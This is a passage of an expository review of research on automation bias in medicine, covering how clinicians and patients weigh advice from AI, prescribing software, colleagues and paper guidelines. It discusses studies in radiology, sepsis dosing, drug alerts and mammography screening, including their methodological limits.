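A triage score on a screen can lead to the same mistake. If the score already includes the patient's rapid breathing and the nurse can also see the breathing rate, she may count the breathing twice. She is probably less likely to do this with the card, because she adds the point for breathing herself. People can therefore give an automated rule too much influence even when they trust it no more than a guideline.

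### Human experts as the other source

Doctors appear to rely about equally on advice from an AI and advice from a human expert. In *Do as AI say*, Susanne Gaube and colleagues asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a brief history and a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. People had written all the advice, but some doctors read that it came from "CHEST-AI" and the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both groups read that their source performed as well as experts in the field.

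Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, on a seven-point scale that combined agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the source again. The other doctors' ratings showed no clear difference. The researchers found no evidence that the label changed how radiologists used the advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. Radiologists performed 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors 38% better.

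The ratings may not be stable either, since physicians rated the AI's advice higher in the group's follow-up study, which used only correct advice.

The researchers' measure of accuracy was closer to a measure of reliance. Doctors said whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, and anyone who rejected a wrong suggestion counted as correct, even if the diagnosis they gave instead was also wrong. Of the radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong suggestions and 28% rejected both. Of the other doctors, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. Neither experience nor attitudes to AI predicted who would accept the wrong suggestions. No group worked without advice, so it is unclear how many of these doctors would have made the same mistakes unaided.

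The experiment also presented advice attributed to a human as early as advice attributed to AI, whereas doctors usually look at a case before they ask a colleague about it. Gaube and colleagues think that early advice may lead doctors to look for features that confirm it. If so, some of the influence of hospital software comes from the timing of its output.

People may also hesitate over an AI's advice before accepting it. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*. They timed 46 members of the public as they agreed or disagreed with verdicts on whether X-rays of arms, legs, hands and feet showed a broken bone. Participants agreed equally often whether the verdict was attributed to "AI" or to "other participants", but took 90 milliseconds longer to respond when it was attributed to AI.

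In a second experiment with another 46 people, the human verdicts came from "trained radiologists". The researchers expected this to make people warier of the AI by comparison, but the delay shrank to 47 milliseconds. Agreement clearly differed only for correct advice that a bone was intact, which people accepted 92% of the time from radiologists and 88% from the AI.

To interpret the delay, van Maanen and colleagues modeled the decision as a race between evidence for agreeing and evidence for disagreeing. The two build up separately, and the person gives whichever answer reaches a threshold first. A slow response could mean that evidence builds up more slowly, perhaps because people find input from an AI less informative. It could also mean that people are more cautious and set a higher threshold.

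The researchers conclude that people set a higher threshold for the AI. The first experiment supports this fairly well, with probabilities between 82% and 99% depending on the type of decision. In the second, three of the four probabilities were between 70% and 83%, and the last was only 31%. A coding error also made the human advice in the first experiment slightly more accurate than the AI's (67% against 64%), which might account for some of the longer delay. The participants worked quickly on images chosen to be easy, so it isn't clear that radiologists would hesitate similarly.

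### Doses from peers and from an AI

Many medical decisions have no agreed right answer, and their guidelines often leave doctors a range of acceptable choices. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied one such decision, how to treat sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients from real hospital records.

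For some patients, the doctors saw only the record. For others, they also saw either a chart of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients or a single dose suggested by the AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. In a fourth version, the AI's dose came with a simple explanation, but this did not increase the dose's influence on the doctors.

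Compared with doctors who saw only the record, those who saw the AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and those who saw their peers' doses shifted it by 70. Only the shift after the AI's suggestion was statistically significant. The pattern was similar for the vasopressor. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced doctors more than their peers did.

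The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The researchers tested each source against the record alone, not against the other source. The gap of 20 millilitres is also small compared with the variation in the shifts, which had standard deviations of more than 80.

The two sources also gave different advice. Suppose a doctor would have given 100 millilitres and her peers usually gave 120. If she adopts their practice completely, her dose rises by 20. If the AI suggests 300 and she goes 45% of the way, her dose rises by 90. The AI seems to have had more influence, even though she gave it a weight of 0.45 and her peers a weight of 1. Something like this could well have happened, because the researchers picked 12 of the 24 patients by hand, and for nine of those, the AI's dose of at least one drug differed from what doctors had given.

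The format may also have mattered. A doctor given a single figure has one dose to follow, whereas a chart of other doctors' choices shows that many doses are acceptable. Software that turns a guideline's range into one recommended number would likewise hide the other acceptable doses, and doctors might follow it more closely than the guideline for that reason alone.

What the doctors said about AI poorly predicted how they used it, as with Gaube's radiologists. Asked afterwards how likely they were to use such a system, senior doctors averaged 2.2 out of 5 and trainees 2.6, although its suggestions had just changed their prescriptions. Doctors with a favourable view of AI didn't follow its doses noticeably more closely than the rest.

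Guidelines are partly meant to make doctors treat similar patients alike, but neither source did this consistently. Doctors' choices became more similar when the suggested dose was lower than they would usually give, but varied more when it was higher.

### Patients and the public

Members of the public rate medical advice lower when they think an AI wrote it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people four written questions and answers about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, but the label named the author as a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. The third label was true because a physician had edited text from ChatGPT.

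In the first experiment, 1,050 people rated advice labelled as AI less reliable and less empathetic than the physician's, each by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. They rated it just as easy to understand. A second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the British population, showed the same pattern, and people also said they were less willing to follow the AI's advice. They rated advice from an AI and a physician together no more reliable than the AI's alone. If patients see triage in the same way, a nurse's approval of an automated score may not reassure them much.

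Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, found a similar gap in a preregistered experiment with 1,502 American adults. Participants read advice from a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The advice covered diet and cholesterol, chest discomfort, and egg freezing. For the first two topics combined, people rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.5 out of 5, the AI nurse's at 3.1 and ChatGPT's at 3.2. The difference between the two AI ratings was small enough to be due to chance, so describing the AI as a medical specialist had no clear benefit.

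The advice itself affected credibility about as much as its source did. Advice that fitted common sense scored 3.5 for credibility, and accurate advice that went against it scored 3.1. This gap was wider for chest discomfort, where the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux instead of going to the emergency room. Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message matters more than the source. Their results support this for judgments of whether the patient should follow the advice, but not for credibility.

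Landrum and colleagues also used the question about freezing eggs to test perceived objectivity, predicting that people would see less political bias in advice from an AI than in advice from a nurse. They wrote neutral, conservative and liberal versions of the advice. People noticed the conservative slant, but they saw no less bias in the AI's advice than in the nurse's. Most saw no political bias, whatever the source, so there was little room for the AI's advice to seem more neutral.

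People who were more sceptical of medicine, for instance because they believed they understood their health better than most doctors do, rated the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18), didn't appear for ChatGPT, and came from an exploratory analysis. But it suggests that some patients might welcome an automated rule because no doctor is involved.

These are mostly measures of trust, taken from people who had noticed the label. Landrum and colleagues excluded everyone who couldn't say where the advice had come from, and Reis and colleagues did the same in their second experiment. On a busy ward, patients may not know that software set their place in the queue.

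Only Reis and colleagues measured anything close to behaviour. At the end of their second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly written the answers. About 19% saved it when they thought the answers came from a physician, 19% when they thought they came from an AI, and 23% when they thought they came from both, but these differences could be due to chance. Saving a link is also very different from acting on medical advice, and none of the participants had asked the questions themselves.

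## The same guideline on paper and in prescribing software

Prescribing software often applies guidelines that doctors already have on paper, so it offers a test of whether people follow a rule more closely when a computer applies it. Any increase seems slight. In trials with real patients, software raised the share who received the recommended care by about six percentage points on average. Doctors also override most of the drug alerts they see. In one simulation, however, medical students usually obeyed alerts that were wrong.

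### From order to override

Take a guideline that patients on the blood thinner warfarin should avoid ibuprofen, because the combination can cause bleeding. If the guideline is on paper, a doctor has to know the rule and notice that it applies. Prescribing software does both:

1. The doctor enters an order for ibuprofen.
2. The software retrieves data from the patient's record, such as current drugs, allergies, age and kidney function.
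3. It compares the order and the data with its stored rules, one of which pairs warfarin with ibuprofen.
4. If a rule matches, an alert appears. Some systems also set defaults, for example by filling in a lower dose for a patient with poor kidney function.
5. The doctor accepts the advice by withdrawing the order or leaving the default in place, or overrides it, often by choosing a reason from a menu.

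Some alerts are "hard stops", which the doctor can't override.

Researchers call this kind of software clinical decision support. Its alerts usually include the reasons for them, unlike the sepsis alerts that some hospitals base on proprietary scores, so trials of it provide more evidence about automation than about opacity. The software can still give a doctor a false alert if the record lists a drug that the patient stopped taking last year, or fail to alert her if the record omits a drug.

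### Why doctors depart from paper guidelines

The classic account is by Cabana, Rand and colleagues (1999), in *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* They reviewed 76 articles, which included 120 surveys of physicians, and sorted the obstacles into seven kinds:

- not knowing that the guideline exists
- not knowing its content well enough to apply it
- disagreeing with it
- doubting one's own ability to carry it out
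- doubting that it will help the patient
- habit
- outside obstacles, such as lack of time, patients' wishes or a confusing guideline

In 36 of the 46 surveys that asked about awareness, at least 10% of physicians didn't know that the guideline existed. In the median survey on each topic, 42% reported habit as an obstacle, 26% doubted that the guideline would work and 13% doubted their own ability. These figures can't be used to rank the obstacles, because the surveys covered different guidelines and most asked about only one kind of obstacle. In *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence* (2011), Lugtenberg, Burgers and colleagues also found that habit was a common obstacle. Of the 264 Dutch general practitioners who replied to their survey, 35% reported difficulty changing their routines.

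Physicians objected to guidelines in general more than to particular ones. At least a tenth disagreed in 41 of 43 questions about guidelines in general, but in only 29 of 47 about a specific guideline. Those who objected to guidelines in general often saw them as "cookbook" medicine or a threat to their autonomy. Stated attitudes may therefore predict doctors' use of a paper guideline as poorly as they predicted use of the AI that suggested sepsis doses.

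Software should help most with the first two obstacles and with forgetting, because the rule appears on the screen when it applies. It does little about disagreement or a patient's refusal. If doctors followed the software more often than the paper, that could be because it reminded them, whether or not they trusted it more.

### What the trials measured

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) provides the largest pooled estimate, from 122 controlled trials covering about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. In the median control group, 39.4% of patients received the care the software would have recommended. Software raised that share by 5.8 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6), so in a typical trial more than half of patients still didn't receive that care. The gain was 4.4 points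 for prescribing and 6.8 for ordering tests.

Gains varied widely between trials. They were 10 points or more in a quarter of the trials, and 62 points in one. Kwan and colleagues couldn't explain most of this variation, although gains were larger in children's care and where few patients had been receiving the recommended care. Patients' health barely changed, with a median gain of 0.3 points in the 30 trials that reported outcomes such as reaching a target blood pressure. In an editorial published with the analysis, Sarkar called the systems' performance "disappointing".

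One reason for the small effects may be that clinicians often don't use the software. In a 2022 meta-analysis summarised by the blog Healthcare Economist, Kouri and colleagues found that clinicians used decision support 34.2% of the time (interval 23.2 to 47.1). Only about one in eight otherwise eligible studies reported how often clinicians used it, so this figure may not be typical.

Kwan's control groups received usual care, and some of their doctors may never have seen the guideline. The 5.8 points therefore combine the effect of automating a rule with the effect of telling doctors about it, so the effect of automation alone could be smaller.

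### Paper and software side by side

Trials that give the control group the same guideline on paper come closer to comparing the triage card with the screen. *Effectiveness of electronic guideline-based implementation systems in ambulatory care settings* (Heselmans, Van de Velde and colleagues, 2009) includes eight such trials outside hospital wards. A system counted as successful if at least half of the measured outcomes improved significantly. By that standard, the software didn't improve care or patients' health in any of the eight. The only significant difference favoured paper. Patients' cardiovascular risk fell more when their doctors had only a risk chart than when they also had a computer system.

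In one of the eight trials, 60 English practices received paper guidelines for both asthma and angina. Half also received software for asthma and the other half received software for angina, so each group served as the control for the other. The software had no significant effect on care for either condition. According to a summary in *Ethical issues in implementation research*, doctors rarely used it.

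Only one of the eight trials replaced the paper guidelines instead of adding software to them. In that trial, 130 physicians used primary care guidelines for four weeks, either as printed text or on a CD-ROM, and the two groups followed them about equally well. Because doctors using the CD-ROM still had to read and interpret the guidelines themselves, the trial shows only that moving the text to a screen made no clear difference.

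The review is old, and Heselmans and colleagues left out simple reminders and drug-interaction alerts, which earlier reviewers had found more effective. Its results apply best to guidelines with several steps. Researchers attributed the failures partly to low use, time pressure and tedious data entry, all of which better software could reduce.

Intensive care provides a closer match, because nurses there adjust insulin doses by a fixed protocol. Rood, Bosman and colleagues (2005), in *Use of a Computerized Guideline for Glucose Regulation*, compared paper and computer versions of one guideline in the same unit. While both were in use, patients' blood sugar was in the target range 54.2% of the time with the computer and 52.9% with paper. In the periods before and after, without the computer version, the figures were 44.3% and 42.3%. Rood and colleagues conclude that the computer improved the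 timing of measurements and the control of blood sugar, but the paper group improved almost as much while the computer was in use. Perhaps working with the computer made staff more careful with the paper version too, or patients in that period were easier to treat.

Software can also improve adherence by doing the arithmetic. MDedge's *electronic insulin protocol reduces time cuts errors* describes a study in which 51 intensive care nurses worked through seven simulated cases with a paper insulin protocol and with a computer version. They made far fewer dosing errors with the computer. A nurse who misreads a table departs from the guideline by accident, so fewer such mistakes don't show that nurses trusted the computer more.

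Later comparisons often don't report how often staff followed either version, which is the figure that matters most here. *Electronic Glycemic Management Systems Versus Conventional Insulin Infusion Protocols in Diabetic Ketoacidosis*, a review published in July 2026, lists at least three studies that left it out.

### Overridden alerts

Doctors often override warnings from prescribing software, which suggests that they don't generally trust a rule more because a machine applies it. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Doctors' most common reasons included that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

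Many alerts should be overridden, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors distrust computers. In most of the studies, pharmacists or physicians checked a sample of overrides against published guidelines. In most of these reviews, they judged more than 80% of allergy overrides appropriate. For drug interactions, the share ranged from none in one study to more than 80% in others, probably because the alerts and the standards reviewers used differed.

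The number of alerts also matters. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals whose systems produced about 4.4 million alerts. Inpatients had 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts and recorded no reason for 37.7%. They would probably also ignore a pharmacist who phoned three times about every prescription.

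Doctors reject many alerts even where a hospital has removed the least useful ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had limited unimportant drug-interaction alerts. Doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers judged 31.8% of a sample of 496 overrides inappropriate. If that share held for all overrides, doctors would have wrongly dismissed about 19% of all the alerts (60% × 31.8%). This estimate is rough because the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. Some of the errors were potentially serious because the drug combinations raised the risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

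These figures are evidence against a general tendency to defer to machines, but they can't rule out over-reliance, because reviewers of overrides look only at the alerts that doctors rejected. If a doctor withdraws a safe drug because of a false alert, the log records an accepted alert. If she misses a dangerous drug because no alert appeared, the log has no entry. To detect either error, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer.

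### When the alerts are wrong

Lyell and colleagues constructed such cases for their simulation, the first test of automation bias with prescribing alerts. They recruited 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Every student worked through nine scenarios, each with a short patient history and a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe. Only one drug on each list was dangerous for that patient.

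Every student worked under three conditions. With correct support, an alert appeared only if the student ordered the dangerous drug. With incorrect support, an alert appeared for a safe drug but not for the dangerous one. With no support, students knew that nothing was checking their orders. In every condition they could open a standard drug reference, and after an alert they could remove the drug or give a reason for overriding the alert.

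An omission error meant prescribing the dangerous drug without correcting the problem, and a commission error meant leaving out the safe drug that the researchers had chosen for comparison:

| | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission errors, share of scenarios | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Commission errors, share of scenarios | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the omission errors that students made without alerts. Incorrect support caused many omission and commission errors, even though the researchers had told students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference and trust it over the alerts if the two disagreed.

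Adding the two rates gives the average number of these errors per scenario, which was about 0.57 with no support, 0.14 with correct support and 1.42 with incorrect support. On these figures, students would do worse with the software than without it only if it were wrong in more than about a third of scenarios. This estimate treats withholding a safe drug and prescribing a dangerous one as equally bad, and assumes that students wouldn't become wary of such unreliable software.

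The design may have exaggerated the omission errors. The false alert and the missed danger always came in the same scenario, so a student who had dealt with the alert may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. Students without support had also just been advised to use the drug reference to find errors, which probably made them more careful.

The commission errors are harder to explain away, but no group got the same false warning from a pharmacist or a printed sheet. Most of the students rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and unsure students might defer to almost any warning. Leaving a drug out may also have felt safer than giving it.

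The students overrode correct alerts in only 8.3% of scenarios, while the lowest average override rate among practising doctors in Poly's review was 46.2%. One likely reason is inexperience, since only seven of the 120 students had any training in electronic prescribing. Another is that they saw few alerts and had heard that these were highly accurate, whereas hospital doctors have dismissed thousands. Similarly, users of AI assistants began with high trust, which fell once they saw errors.

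The omission errors point to a difference between software and paper. When software usually sends alerts, a doctor can take the absence of one as a sign that the patient has already been checked and cleared, an impression that a triage card or a printed list of drug interactions never gives. A colleague who normally checks prescriptions could have the same effect as the software, so the cause may be the expectation of a second check rather than anything specific to machines.

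### Timing, defaults, effort and records

Software can change what doctors do even if they trust it no more than paper. The clearest evidence concerns when the advice appears. Heselmans and colleagues include a trial with 77 Dutch primary care physicians that compared two versions of a system for screening and treating abnormal blood fats. One version displayed its advice automatically, and the other only when the doctor asked. The automatic version improved care compared with usual practice, but the on-request version did not. Both were software, so greater trust in computers can't easily explain the difference. However, a smaller trial of advice on depression found no difference between an active and a passive version, and across the trials that compared software with usual care, Heselmans and colleagues found no significant advantage for automatic advice.

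Defaults can raise adherence even when the doctor makes no judgement about the source. If software fills in a dose of 5 milligrams and the doctor would be content with either 5 or 10, she will probably leave it at 5. She might follow a dose printed in bold on a paper form just as readily. In a related finding, Kwan and colleagues report that systems that let doctors carry out the recommended action within the tool, for instance by ordering the suggested test, had gains 4.4 points larger than other systems (interval 0.9 to 7.9).

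The **effort** of overriding works in the opposite direction, because it discourages doctors from departing from the advice. In Kwan's analysis, systems that required doctors to record a reason for not following the advice had gains 4.8 points larger than those that didn't (interval 0.1 to 9.6), a difference nearly as large as the average effect of decision support. Similarly, in the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, workers left more errors uncorrected if they had to type a correction. Poly and colleagues cite evidence that hard stops, the extreme case, may reduce inappropriate overrides, but nearly everyone will follow a rule that the software enforces, including doctors who think it is wrong.

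Requiring a reason also creates a record that a manager may read, or a lawyer if the patient is harmed. The 4.8 points could come from doctors' fear of being judged by these readers, from the extra typing, or from a useful pause to reconsider. Kwan's figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

Kwan and colleagues' results may not show that requiring a reason works, because they compared different trials, and hospitals that demand reasons may differ in other ways. When they considered several features together, their final model kept only children's care and low starting adherence as predictors of larger gains. A better test would randomly assign doctors to see the same alert with or without having to give a reason for overriding it, and would credit the alert to software for some doctors and to a pharmacist for others. Comparing doctors' responses to the two labels would measure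 trust in the source. The test would also measure the effect of requiring a reason, which takes effort and leaves a record.

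## Radiologists shown wrong mammogram ratings

Radiologists rate mammograms much less accurately after software suggests a wrong rating. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) that the least experienced readers chose the right category for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. No group received the same wrong ratings from a colleague, so the experiment can't show whether readers followed the advice because it came from a machine. However, in a large Swedish trial, screening with AI support found more cancers than screening without it.

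### Suggested cancer categories

Radiologists use a standard scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System) to record how suspicious a mammogram looks. Categories 1 and 2 mean that the breast looks normal or has a harmless finding, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. The category helps doctors decide what to do next, such as whether to take a biopsy, but it isn't a diagnosis. BI-RADS is a guideline, and software that suggests a category is an automated decision rule with the same kind of output.

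Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI system. The system was simulated, and the researchers controlled its suggestions. For each mammogram, it showed a suggested category and a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks areas of interest. The radiologist then chose a category. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

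| Readers | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Right category after right advice | Right category after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the problem, but even readers with over ten years of practice were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. The researchers also measured how far readers followed suggestions that were too high. This bias averaged 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

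The inexperienced readers had some reason to defer. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, they rated the system's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2. The system was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms, but someone with five months of practice may not have been able to tell which 12 suggestions were wrong. The very experienced readers probably could have, so their results are the clearest sign of over-reliance, though there were only five such readers.

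No group accepted all of the system's suggestions. Even when a suggestion was correct, readers in each group chose a wrong category nearly a fifth of the time.

### Limits of the experiment

The experiment probably doesn't show how often radiologists make such mistakes at work. As Sánchez points out, 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and the readings had no consequences for patients. Radiologists might be more careful with a real patient, but they might also check less if the software had been right hundreds of times in a row.

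The study also had no group that read the mammograms without advice, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The 60-point gap among inexperienced readers comes from comparing their results on different mammograms. If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read, part of the gap would have existed without the software.

Mammography would suit a matched comparison like Gaube's, in which wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, so researchers could present the same wrong category as either an AI's rating or a colleague's opinion.

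The role of opacity is just as uncertain, because the experiment didn't compare the system with one that gave its reasons. The heatmap could direct readers to part of the image but couldn't show why the system had chosen a category. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions, none of which the experiment tested.

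Changing the order of work might also help. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's output. Pesapane calls this the cheapest protection available against anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first answer one sees.

### Cancers without a prompt

Concern about software in mammography is older than current AI systems. Earlier programs, known as computer-aided detection, placed marks called prompts on areas that might be cancer. Radiologists could ignore a wrong prompt, but it was harder for them to guard against the program failing to mark a cancer.

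Suppose a mammogram has a faint cancer in one corner, and the program puts two prompts elsewhere. The radiologist checks both, decides they are harmless, and moves on. Without the program, she might have searched the whole image and found the cancer. She has made an omission error by taking the absence of a prompt as a sign that the rest of the breast is clear, as a doctor might with a missing drug alert.

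In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied the effects of incorrect prompts from a computer program. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises the early research as showing that wrong output from the program led readers to miss cancers they had read correctly unaided. In 2013, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues found that the effect depended on the reader's skill. With the program, the share of cancers found rose by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from normal tissue and fell by 14.5 points among the six best readers.

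The best readers lost the most when prompts were missing, whereas the most experienced readers in Dratsch's experiment lost the least when shown wrong categories. A missing prompt can only do harm if the reader would otherwise have found the cancer. Skilled readers find more of the difficult cancers that a program overlooks, so missing prompts can harm their performance more. But they can check a wrong category against the image.

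US hospitals widely adopted computer-aided detection before anyone had established that it helped. Pesapane recounts that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women didn't show the expected benefit. In one of them, Fenton and colleagues found that accuracy was lower with the software (0.871) than without it (0.919), on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Newer systems can cause omission errors too. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the UK's NHS screening services.

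The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, read the same ones with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose mammograms on which the AI made many errors, including 14 cancers that it missed. The typical reader found about ten of these 14 cancers unaided (71%) and five or six with the AI (39%).

By contrast, wrong marks improved readers' accuracy. On 14 mammograms without cancer where the AI had marked something, readers cleared 21% unaided and 39% with the AI. The scores beside the marks may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI's three marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did with the AI.

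Both results would also follow if the readers had become less willing to call women back in the second round. Everyone read the set without the AI first, so the design can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of a second reading.

Eye-tracking showed that when the AI had missed a cancer, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points a second, compared with 0.47 when they read without AI. Pesapane attributes the missed cancers to this drop, but it seems to be only part of the explanation, because the rate fell by 6% while the share of cancers found fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

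AI support can also direct radiologists' attention usefully. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This shift should help them find cancers the AI marks, but make them more likely to miss cancers it doesn't mark.

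### Experience and time pressure

Studies of other medical images include readings without AI, which Dratsch's experiment lacked. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). When the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers did so in 14 readings with the AI and 18 without it, and very experienced readers did so in 19 either way.

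In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images of tissue, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts worked under a time limit on half of the images in each session.

The AI improved the experts' performance overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right unaided switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice, which is within the 6% to 11% that Goddard found in earlier medical studies. Time pressure didn't make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some experts might also have changed their answers over two weeks without any advice, but no group repeated the task unaided to measure how many would.

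The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. For example, an expert who first said 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would finish just below 50%. The AI's influence grew when time was short. Rosbach and colleagues call this influence anchoring, although averaging two estimates is sensible if they are about equally accurate. Averaging becomes a problem when experts move just as far towards a bad estimate as towards a good one.

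Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a doctor's confidence in a decision made with software may partly reflect the software's influence.

Experience gave less protection in a Swedish study of ear infections. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums. Participants had 30 seconds per photograph to decide whether the eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or had an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with made-up AI probabilities that pointed to the right answer for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

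Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. It rose from 67% to 83% on the photographs with correct advice, but fell from 41% to 25% on those with wrong advice. Before seeing the AI's suggestions, participants gave 322 correct answers on the three photographs with wrong advice, and they then abandoned 174 of them (54%). Another 44 answers went from wrong to correct despite the wrong advice, so people also changed their answers for other reasons.

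On the three photographs with wrong advice, accuracy fell by 20 points among doctors with at least 11 years' experience, from 56% to 36%, and by 15 to 18 points in the other groups. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the AI misled less experienced doctors more often, but the experienced doctors did best with wrong advice only because they had started well ahead. These differences between groups are uncertain, because only three photographs had wrong advice and the most experienced group had only 34 doctors.

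The ear study also shows why Dratsch's missing baseline matters. With the AI, accuracy was 58 points lower on the three photographs with wrong advice than on those with right advice. But it was already 26 points lower before anyone saw the advice, because those three were harder. The wrong advice itself lowered accuracy by 16 points.

### When an aid does more harm than good

Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how much right advice helps, how much wrong advice harms, and how often the advice is wrong. The aid stops being useful when its error rate reaches this level:

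break-even error rate = gain from right advice / (gain from right advice + loss from wrong advice)

For Dratsch's inexperienced readers, this calculation requires an assumption about their unaided accuracy, taken here as 70% for every mammogram. Right advice then raises accuracy by 9.7 points, to 79.7%, and wrong advice lowers it by 50.2 points, to 19.8%, about five times as large a change. The break-even rate is 9.7 / (9.7 + 50.2), or about 16%. If a larger share of the suggestions is wrong, the aid lowers overall accuracy.

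In the experiment's main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. At that rate, accuracy would be about 62%, below the assumed 70%.

The break-even rate depends heavily on the accuracy assumed for unaided readers. It is 33% if they would have been right 60% of the time, and 8% if 75% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the mammograms with wrong advice were no harder than the others.

Hedman's figures don't depend on such assumptions, because participants diagnosed every photograph unaided. Right advice raised accuracy by 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by 16, so the AI would have done more harm than good only if it had been wrong more than half the time. It was wrong on 14% of the photographs. The 16-point loss is based on only three photographs, so the 50% threshold is rough.

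These calculations also weight all mistakes equally. In breast screening, a missed cancer usually matters more than an unnecessary follow-up test, so an aid could raise the share of right answers and still leave patients worse off.

### The Swedish screening trial

The MASAI trial tested AI support on patients in Sweden's breast screening programme. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

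The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University's account of the trial.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
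| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

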